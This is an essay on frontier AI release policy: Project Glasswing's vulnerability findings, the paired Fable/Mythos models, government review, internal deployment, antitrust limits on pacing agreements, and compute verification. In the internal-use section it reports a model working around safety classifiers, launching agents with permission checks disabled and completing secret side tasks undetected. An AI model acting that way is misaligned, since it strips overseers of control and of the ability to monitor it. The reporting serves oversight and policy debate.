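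Few of the findings had been fixed even after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, could not reconcile the two. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of the findings. The main reason is that people have to verify each finding before it goes to a maintainer, and about nine-tenths had not yet reached one. Many findings may also matter less than Anthropic thought. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

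The security expert Bruce Schneier is more dismissive in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without publishing the details. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are some evidence against his first claim, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. But carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding a vulnerability. His second objection is harder to answer. Anthropic cannot publish unrepaired vulnerabilities without helping attackers, but withholding them makes it difficult for outsiders to judge whether restricting access to the model was necessary.

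A weaker model did well when its users could repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. The comparison is rough, since nobody has shown that these flaws were as serious as those the stronger model found. But it suggests that defenders were held back more by their capacity to make repairs than by the strength of their model. If so, a developer that restricts its best model can still help many defenders by giving them a slightly older one and paying people to verify and fix the flaws it finds.

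### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had repeated on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. That update did not specify a test the safeguards would have to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had already been close to finishing them or its standard was flexible.

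The public version refused or redirected many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. TechSpot reports that when its safeguards triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead without the user being told. Anthropic also designed Fable 5 to detect distillation. At the same time, Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

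The American government soon intervened. The Next Web dates "the shutdown" of Fable 5 to 12 June, three days after its release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that officials might worry because Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release, and if Fable's safeguards were easy to bypass, people would have much the same model.

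Anthropic nevertheless kept the paired design. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) sets out the main differences:

- **Fable 5.1** is open to the public. It helps anyone look for flaws in source code, but blocks other risky requests in cybersecurity and biology.
- **Mythos 5.1** is for vetted people and organisations. At launch it relaxed the life-science safeguards for members of one verification programme, and Anthropic planned to relax the cyber safeguards through another.

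According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. A hospital in Kenya needs to defend itself about as much as one in Ohio does, so a rule based on nationality is a crude way to separate defenders from attackers. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals and divided it into three access tiers, so that teams could apply for the one that suited their work.

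The paired release is clearly better than releasing a model to everybody or to nobody. Most people want a model for tasks unrelated to hacking or pathogens, and they can have it while Anthropic checks the few who need more access. *Made with Fable 5.1* says Anthropic changed the safeguards in response to customers. According to the system card, there are fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but the classifiers will still block some harmless work because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

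One drawback of identical weights is that anyone who steals Fable 5.1 has also stolen Mythos 5.1, and anyone who gets round all of Fable's safeguards can use the restricted abilities without applying. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of critical severity when it released the model, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out. The system card also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore has good reason to vet people before they reach the model, rather than let them tell it that they are security professionals.

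### GPT-6 Astra and the government's review

OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. The public version, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that the company would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decides who belongs in each tier.

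The government examined Astra first. In the week before Fable 5 appeared, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked companies to provide new models 30 days before general release and divided the testing among several national security bodies. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* describes the resulting framework as a voluntary one that gives officials access for up to 30 days. Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the process productive and said that, although it was voluntary, "we of course did it".

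Officials can use such a review to warn agencies and operators of critical systems before a release. But the White House does not plan to publish the framework, so the public cannot know what officials test for or what happens when they find a problem. Thirty days is also a short time for testing. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up research, though a test for one dangerous ability can be much quicker. The order also covers only models that a company is about to release, so a developer could use a much stronger model internally for a year without triggering a review.

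### Anthropic's pause in November

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company's classifiers for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause is to last until the classifiers improve. It is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model, and earlier models remain available. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Fable and Mythos.

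In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls. None of the other 2026 restrictions described above limited internal use, which matters more for the pace of development than the pause in releases does.

Amodei called the delays costly, but investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the long-term cost, especially as the same essay contained much other news. The pause does show that a listed company can withhold a product for safety reasons without an immediate fall in its share price, but not that the company would do so for a year while a rival sold something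 similar.

### How long control lasts

A developer controls only its own model, so it can limit access to an ability only until someone else releases a comparable model without the safeguards. Open-weight developers usually do so eventually. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months. If the lag for Mythos Preview was typical, open models would have matched its cyber skills between August and November 2026.

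These are averages, and a particular ability can take more or less time to spread. A jump that depended on a very large training run may be hard to copy, while a simple trick may leak within weeks. Attackers may also get an ability earlier by stealing a model or bypassing its safeguards. Estimates of this kind can also understate the developer's lead, because they usually compare release dates. If a developer finishes a model two months before releasing it and an open equivalent follows four months after the release, the developer's lead is six months.

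Whether a restriction works also depends on other closed developers. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview would have achieved little if a rival had sold an unrestricted equivalent in May. Each public release may also help rivals, including those in China, catch up through distillation.

### What six months are worth

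Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers get an equivalent. If defenders need three months to fix the flaws it finds in their systems, they finish three months before attackers can use their own model to look for the same flaws. If they need twelve months, half of the systems are still vulnerable when attackers get their model.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the head start matters less in the second case. Assume that defenders make repairs at a steady rate, and measure exposure by adding up the share of systems still vulnerable in each month after attackers get the tool. Writing *T* for the months that repairs take and *H* for the head start, the total is:

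exposure = (T − H)² / 2T, or zero if H is at least T

The result is in months of full exposure, so 2 means as much exposure as leaving every system vulnerable for two months:

| Time needed for repairs | No head start | Four months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A six-month head start lets the slow defenders complete only half of their repairs, but it removes three-quarters of their exposure. It saves them the equivalent of 4.5 months of full exposure, compared with 1.5 months for the fast defenders. A head start can therefore be very valuable even if it is too short to prevent all harm.

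The assumptions are generous in some respects, because attackers will look for unrepaired systems and a single remaining flaw may be enough to break into a network. Defenders can improve on the figures by repairing power grids and hospitals first, but they can also do much worse if they start late. In Project Glasswing, about nine-tenths of the findings had not reached a maintainer after almost five months. If a group that needs twelve months for repairs learns of a flaw only one month before attackers do, its exposure is 5.0 months instead of 1.5, so the delay in passing on the findings cancels most of the benefit of the restriction.

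A head start is less useful against biological weapons than against software flaws, because nobody can patch the human immune system the way they can patch code. The extra months help mainly if governments use them for measures such as screening DNA orders, and many of those measures take years. A developer may therefore reasonably withhold help with pathogens for much longer than help with finding software flaws.

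### What a fast step does to the head start

In a fast step, new dangerous abilities appear more often, so defenders have to respond to several at once. The average number of repair programmes under way is:

programmes under way = time each one takes / time between new abilities

If each programme takes twelve months and a new ability appears every six months, defenders have two programmes running at once. If a new ability appears every month, they have twelve. Even if every programme has a six-month head start, the same engineers have to staff them all, so each will probably take longer, which makes the backlog worse.

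The head start may also shrink, because rivals can use AI to speed up their own research. If a six-month head start fell to three, defenders who need three months would only just finish in time. Those who need twelve would be exposed for 3.4 months instead of 1.5.

AI will also help with repairs, which could offset some of the problem. A company with modern systems might find, fix and test a flaw in an afternoon. But a hospital may have to wait until it can safely take a machine out of service, and an old industrial controller may have no supplier left to update it. A fast step is therefore likely to widen the gap between defenders who can automate their repairs and those who can't.

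### The gap inside the company

Withholding a model from the public does not stop its developer from using it for research. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in the weeks before announcing it. Anthropic could also have used the model for AI research, which Project Glasswing did not restrict.

The public got access to Anthropic's Mythos class of models nine weeks after the company announced it. A nine-week delay never leaves society more than one generation behind if a new generation appears every six months, but it usually leaves society two behind if one appears every month. At that monthly pace, a six-month delay leaves society six generations behind. Schools, courts and security teams would then be adapting to a model that the company's own researchers considered obsolete, and the developer might learn little about its current systems from the failures users reported.

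Controlled release could even speed up the step a little. Serving a popular model to millions of customers takes many chips, and a developer that keeps the model to itself can use them for experiments instead. The effect would weaken over time, since a developer with less revenue can buy fewer chips. But if the step lasts only a year, the developer may already own most of the hardware it needs.

Internal use has its own risks because staff often give a model more freedom than customers do. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 per million, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its users' tasks rather than pursue its own aim. More worryingly, Anthropic found the model unusually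 good at completing secret side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

Directly controlling how developers use their models internally is better than having them release the models sooner. Supporters of wide access can use all of this to argue for earlier release, on the grounds that secrecy is the real danger. Earlier release would narrow the gap, but it would also give attackers the abilities that the restriction was meant to deny them.

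### Letting outsiders see internal models

The most direct remedy is to give outsiders access to models before release. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, CyberScoop reports, and Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Evaluators can test the model researchers are actually using, watch how quickly research is accelerating and notice if a company describes a model's use as a small internal trial when half its staff depend on it. Their value depends on what they may see and publish, and Mowshowitz has questioned how much access they really get.

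Reporting duties would cover companies that don't voluntarily admit outside reviewers. Amodei's proposed law would close the loophole in the present 30-day review by requiring risk assessments before a developer uses a model internally, not just before its release. A useful report would probably state when staff began to use the model, which dangerous abilities it has and how much AI research it performs.

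Companies may satisfy such a duty on paper without changing much. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the internal records a company uses to make decisions, instead of a document its lawyers wrote to comply.

A developer can also use each new model for safety work before using it to build the next, as Anthropic plans to do during its 14-day wait. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, this work can start as soon as the company has approved a model for internal use. The company's lead over the public then does some good, because the company uses that time to find flaws and strengthen monitoring. Two weeks is not long for this, since the slow defenders in the example above would have completed only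 about 4% of their repairs by then.

Outside defenders could use the same waiting period. If a developer gave vetted security teams a new model on the day its own safety staff received it, the teams could start work weeks or months earlier, without a wider public release. Project Glasswing shows that a company can arrange this for a few hundred organisations, but that it also has to pay for people to verify the results.

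If only evaluators and vetted partners can use a model, other people have little chance to adapt to it. A school cannot change its exams to suit a model that only METR has tried, and voters can hardly judge a risk they know only from a redacted report. Developers could help by publishing a plain account of what their unreleased models can do, perhaps with demonstrations. The drawback is that this would give rivals some idea of what is possible, but legislators would at least know how far those models were ahead of the public ones.

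## Whether governments could coordinate in time

A company can withhold a model in a day. Governments occasionally move almost as fast, but some kinds of action take them years:

| Action | Time it took |
|---|---|
| American officials restrict Fable 5 after its release | 3 days |
| Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord after the Hugging Face break-in | About 11 weeks |
| American chip rule, from taking effect to the deadline for existing operators | 90 days |
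| EU AI Act, from first draft to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | More than 5 years |
| American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, from first talks to signature | About 6 years |

The chip rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, took effect on 19 November 2026. Some operators that already serve these companies have until 17 February to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

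If the step takes 18 months and governments need six months to recognise what is happening, they have a year left to act. That is long enough for an export rule or a voluntary accord, but far too short for a law like the AI Act or a missile treaty. One government can therefore probably act in time on companies within its reach, but rival governments starting from nothing probably can't coordinate in time.

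Diplomats can conclude a treaty quickly if they have already done most of the work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a nuclear test ban for years, then settled a partial one in less than two weeks in July 1963. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Governments may similarly agree quickly on AI limits they can monitor without inspections and argue for much longer about the rest.

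A coordinated slowdown would need four things:

- governments that can see what companies do with unreleased models
- legal power to delay training or internal use
- antitrust permission, if companies are to agree on limits among themselves
- ways for rival states to check each other

### What exists and whom it binds

The main American agreement is voluntary, and no law punishes a company that breaks its promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press says covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. An auditor could help the government see the companies' internal research, but only if officials can read the auditor's reports.

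Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Clayton must also develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. A ready plan could save weeks in an emergency, but planning and consulting don't give anyone authority to stop a training run. The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so the task force deals with the misuse of AI rather than the pace of its development.

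California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. This gives the state some visibility but no power to delay anything. Congress could create that power, and Democrats won majorities in the November elections. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". But Trump opposes strong regulation and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

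The European Union has the strongest binding powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model within the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

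However, the Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. Excluding a model from the European market would also have little effect on a developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers. The Commission can make a company more careful about what it sells, and perhaps learn how the company built it, but it would struggle to slow recursive self-improvement in California or Beijing.

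There is even less coordination between the United States and China. In September they established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More than six weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release.

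Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. In a broader version from China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump they should ensure that AI "remains under human control". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither version limits the pace of AI development.

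The incident channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick and credible explanation might prevent retaliation. The two leaders should have another chance to extend these arrangements in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

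### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American companies could coordinate before any law required them to, but doing so might break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids rivals to agree to reduce output. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a pacing agreement as an agreement to reduce output or to slow innovation, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at their paying subscribers' expense.

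Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want regulation and an exemption together. The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

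Lehane is probably right about companies talking to one another, but agreeing on a pace is different. A 2014 government statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, a model's capabilities or when to release it. Companies can therefore warn one another with some confidence about a dangerous behaviour, but may not be able to agree to stop training until they have fixed it.

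Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat such an agreement. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, thinks the law should protect a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe, because preventing one increases output in the end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. European regulators once fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions by more than the law required. The case suggests that companies should agree on a minimum standard of safety and leave each other free to exceed it.

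The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan. It reopened this programme in July and four weeks later withdrew a letter from 1987, according to *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026). Such a letter also doesn't stop customers from suing. Even a full American exemption from antitrust law would leave the EU free to object. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Law360, 2026) reports that the EU's antitrust chief thinks competition reduces AI's risks.

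A law that orders every developer to slow down avoids most of these difficulties, because companies can obey it without making agreements with each other. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to voluntary pacing, which is also the kind companies could start soonest.

### How rivals could check each other

To verify a limit on training, inspectors have to find the chips, find the buildings that hold many of them, and learn what the chips are doing.

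Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so their sales records provide a starting list of chips. Inspectors can then visit data centres and check serial numbers against that list. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted server and signing the reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai.

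The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Counts of chips legally delivered to China could therefore miss more than two-fifths of the compute its companies use.

Large data centres are much easier to find. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines without the owner's permission. But a developer can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a new model with little change visible from outside.

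Inspecting the workload solves that problem, but requires cooperation. Auditors inside a company can read the schedules that assign chips to jobs and question the staff. METR's work at Anthropic shows this is feasible for a willing company, though governments would want broader access. Rival states would not let each other's inspectors read their code or copy their models. Under one proposal, developers would save regular snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer both sides trust, check that the results match the snapshots, and add up the declared work. If the chips could have done much more work than was declared, the developer would have to explain the difference.

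| Method | Does it work today? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Partly | Smuggled chips and remote users |
| Monitoring large data centres | Yes, for finding them | What the chips are doing |
| Inspecting workloads inside a willing company | Yes, on a small scale | Whatever the company hides or redacts |
| Inspecting workloads between rival states | Not yet | Undeclared sites and small experiments |

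Research that uses little compute is harder for governments to monitor than a large training run. A frontier run might occupy 100,000 chips for three months, while researchers could test a new training method on 100 chips over the same period. Those 100 chips use about as much power as an ordinary commercial building.

Random checks also become much less effective. Suppose inspectors examine 60 random pieces of a data centre's work. If 5% of the work is forbidden training, their sample has a 95% chance of including some of it. If forbidden experiments take up 0.1%, the chance is only 6%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. Even then they might not recognise what they had found, since a small experiment can look like permitted work on a narrow application. Its result may also be an idea that a researcher can remember, whereas a training run produces a model that people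 have to store.

A limit that inspectors can enforce only on large training runs would miss more of the research as AI takes it over, because much of the work would then look like serving customers. The limit would still slow the loop in which AI improves AI, since developers need a large run to turn most discoveries into a new frontier model, at least until better methods make smaller runs sufficient.

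### What a slowdown would do to the American lead

Without such checks, the United States might have to slow down while China continued. The earlier calculation of how long a lead would last assumed that China would keep its present speed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, argues that China would slow down too, because its companies depend so much on American work:

1. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind, close to Epoch AI's estimate.
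2. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months by distilling American models.
4. Without American work to follow, China would therefore be 13 to 14 months behind.

Chinese companies may gain somewhat more than this from following American ones, because they can also copy published methods, steal secrets, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. The American lead is probably also longer than estimated, since these estimates too are based on release dates.

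ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to slow down. In one, the government restricts what companies may use, such as compute or AI that automates research. This would cost part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of it costs 3.25 months:

| Compute American companies keep for development | Advantage over China | Lead without following | Lead if following recovers half |
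|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | About 5 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | About 3 months |
| A sixteenth | None | None | None |

The table is a rough extrapolation from past trends and covers only limits on compute. Restricting AI's role in research could be a much greater disadvantage. If AI doubles the pace of research, as METR found at Anthropic, and only Chinese companies are allowed to use it fully, they would gain an advantage that the table leaves out.

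In the other scenario, American companies develop at full speed but wait longer to release each model. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese companies get their material six months later, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. Holding models back would not slow the step, as ChinaTalk recognises. It would also make China look stronger than it was, because the newest public American models would be six months older. Politicians who judged the race by public benchmarks might then abandon a policy that was working.

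American companies are already making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning is also less of an obstacle in programming, where copiers can still see the model's actions and test whether its code works. If the safeguards succeed, a slowdown would set Chinese companies back less, because they would already have lost much of what they gained by following American ones. The United States would therefore enter the slowdown with a longer lead but lose it faster than if copying had stayed easy.

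The November chip rule could widen the gap too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both forecasts were made within weeks of the rule, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier rules.

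Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, that the United States' lead of a few months in research matters less than its advantage in hardware. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with part of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If China used half its compute for research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

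Parrack adds that moving more slowly might lose little time overall because accidents also cause delays, as OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release have shown. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.

One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If the American company's Chinese counterpart holds a quarter of China's compute, pooling would quadruple its compute and put it slightly ahead. This is a serious problem for a country that relies on several competing developers, although the American government could respond by letting them share compute for defence.

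Export controls might also fail. Smuggling or better Chinese chips could quadruple China's compute, which would reduce the ninefold advantage to just over twofold. That probably wouldn't happen within a few months, so it is a weaker objection to a short slowdown than to one that lasts ten years.

Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident if officials misjudged a rival's hidden progress, much as outsiders misjudged Anthropic's. A mistaken slowdown would be easier to correct if it had moved chips from research to serving customers than if it had closed data centres, because the chips could return to research. But extra chips would help less if China had already automated its research and the United States had not.

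The estimates suggest that the United States has room for a moderate slowdown, but they don't determine how large a lead is enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington, and none of them had a clear answer. Many wanted to get further ahead before slowing down, which could postpone a slowdown forever if no lead ever feels safe.

Racing may also be more dangerous than losing the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that in a race, the United States could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of AI. A race could cause a war because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Governments short of time might also let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. A state that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might risk an attack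 rather than wait.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. China's chip policy gives their view some support. Hindustan Times reports that China has effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States allows Nvidia to sell there, to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic ones. A government determined to win the race within a year or two would presumably take every chip it could get. But China's attitude could change quickly if its leaders came to expect a short step to superintelligence.

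### Starting at home

If the United States can slow down for a while without an agreement, its government doesn't have to wait for the slowest part of coordination. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make this case for the AI Futures Project, whose own Plan A begins with an international deal. They think the government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, and that this would slow China as well, since its companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. They propose four kinds of rule:

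- **A temporary pause.** Companies could not improve their frontier models at all. The government might enforce this by making them use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies might have to spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for secret research.
- **An age limit for AI researchers.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
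- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger, and the law might require companies to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month.

The pause is the simplest to check, because auditors only have to confirm that no training is taking place. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The compute shares would be easy to audit in principle, but a company might route its own research through a friendly customer. Publishing a quarter of its work would discourage a company from passing off capability research as safety research, although rivals in China could read the results.

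The age limit is a much stricter version of Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait. If a new generation appeared every month, developers would have to use models nine generations old. The risk limit is the most flexible, since a company with convincing safeguards could move faster. Lifland and colleagues consider it the ideal if governments carry it out well, but they admit that it depends on subjective estimates, which makes it vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials. It might also be less strict than it sounds, since a steady risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year.

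Domestic rules are easier to verify than a treaty because American auditors can enter American companies and read their records. A government that can enforce a new chip rule within 90 days could probably require the first compute reports about as quickly, if it had the legal authority. At present the Trump administration's opposition is a bigger obstacle than the time needed to set up audits.

Lifland and colleagues want international rules to replace domestic ones as early as possible. China would have little reason to trust auditors who answer to the American government. But those auditors would learn which records reveal hidden research and how companies try to avoid the limits, and negotiators could use those lessons to design inspections both countries would accept.

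## How to decide when the speed is unknown

A government that wanted domestic limits on AI could probably put the first of them into force within months, but it would have to decide whether to do so without knowing how fast the step would be. It could compare its options by estimating what each would gain or lose in a fast step and in a slow one, then weighting the results by how likely each speed is.

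### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose the step is fast with probability *p*, and a fast step causes a loss of 100 if governments do not coordinate. Coordination prevents 30 of that loss. It costs 3 whether the step is fast or slow, and in a slow step it prevents nothing. Then:

gain from coordinating now = 30*p* − 3

The gain is positive if *p* is above 10%, and is 3 when *p* is 20%. Governments can therefore have good reason to coordinate against a fast step even if they think it probably won't happen, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

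Governments could also prepare without coordinating yet. They might spend 0.5 on inspectors, draft rules and better measurement, and coordinate only if they see a warning. Suppose the warning comes in time in 80% of fast steps, and 10% of slow steps produce a false alarm. With *p* at 20%, the result is:

| What happens | Probability | Gain or loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast step, warning in time | 16% | +27 | +4.32 |
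| Fast step, no warning in time | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Slow step, false alarm | 8% | −3 | −0.24 |
| Slow step, no alarm | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | Certain | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **+3.58** |

Preparing is slightly better than coordinating now, because governments that prepare rarely coordinate unnecessarily. But if the warning came in time in fewer than about 69% of fast steps, coordinating now would be better.

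Opponents of government control would put the downside of coordination far above 3, since officials might abuse the powers it gives them. If the downside is 7, coordinating now loses 1, while preparing still gains 2.62. The danger of abuse is therefore a much stronger argument against coordinating now than against preparing.

The best option also depends on *p*:

| Cost of coordination | Do nothing | Prepare | Coordinate now |
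|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *p* below 4% | 4–27% | Above 27% |
| 7 | *p* below 6% | 6–53% | Above 53% |

People with very different estimates of *p* can therefore agree on what to do. At the lower cost, people should prepare whether they think a fast step is 5% or 25% likely.

However, 20% may be too low. Davidson and Houlden put the probability of a large acceleration once AI research is fully automated at about 60%. If *p* is roughly that high, coordinating now is the best choice, even at the higher cost. But the benefit of coordination is just as uncertain. If coordination prevented only 15 of the loss and cost 7, *p* would have to exceed 73% for acting now to be the best choice.

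### What a warning is worth

A warning has value only if it can change what governments do. In the example, the chance of a fast step rises from 20% to 67% after an alarm and falls to about 5% if there is none. Coordination has a downside of 3 and is worthwhile when the chance of a fast step is above 10%, so governments should coordinate after an alarm and hold back without one. Even with a perfect warning, they would gain 5.4, only 2.4 more than by coordinating now, before subtracting the effort of obtaining the warning.

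METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, estimated how likely rapid acceleration would be if particular evaluations produced particular results. Governments could use such estimates to decide which measurements to pay for, and they would have little reason to wait for a result that would barely change anyone's forecast.

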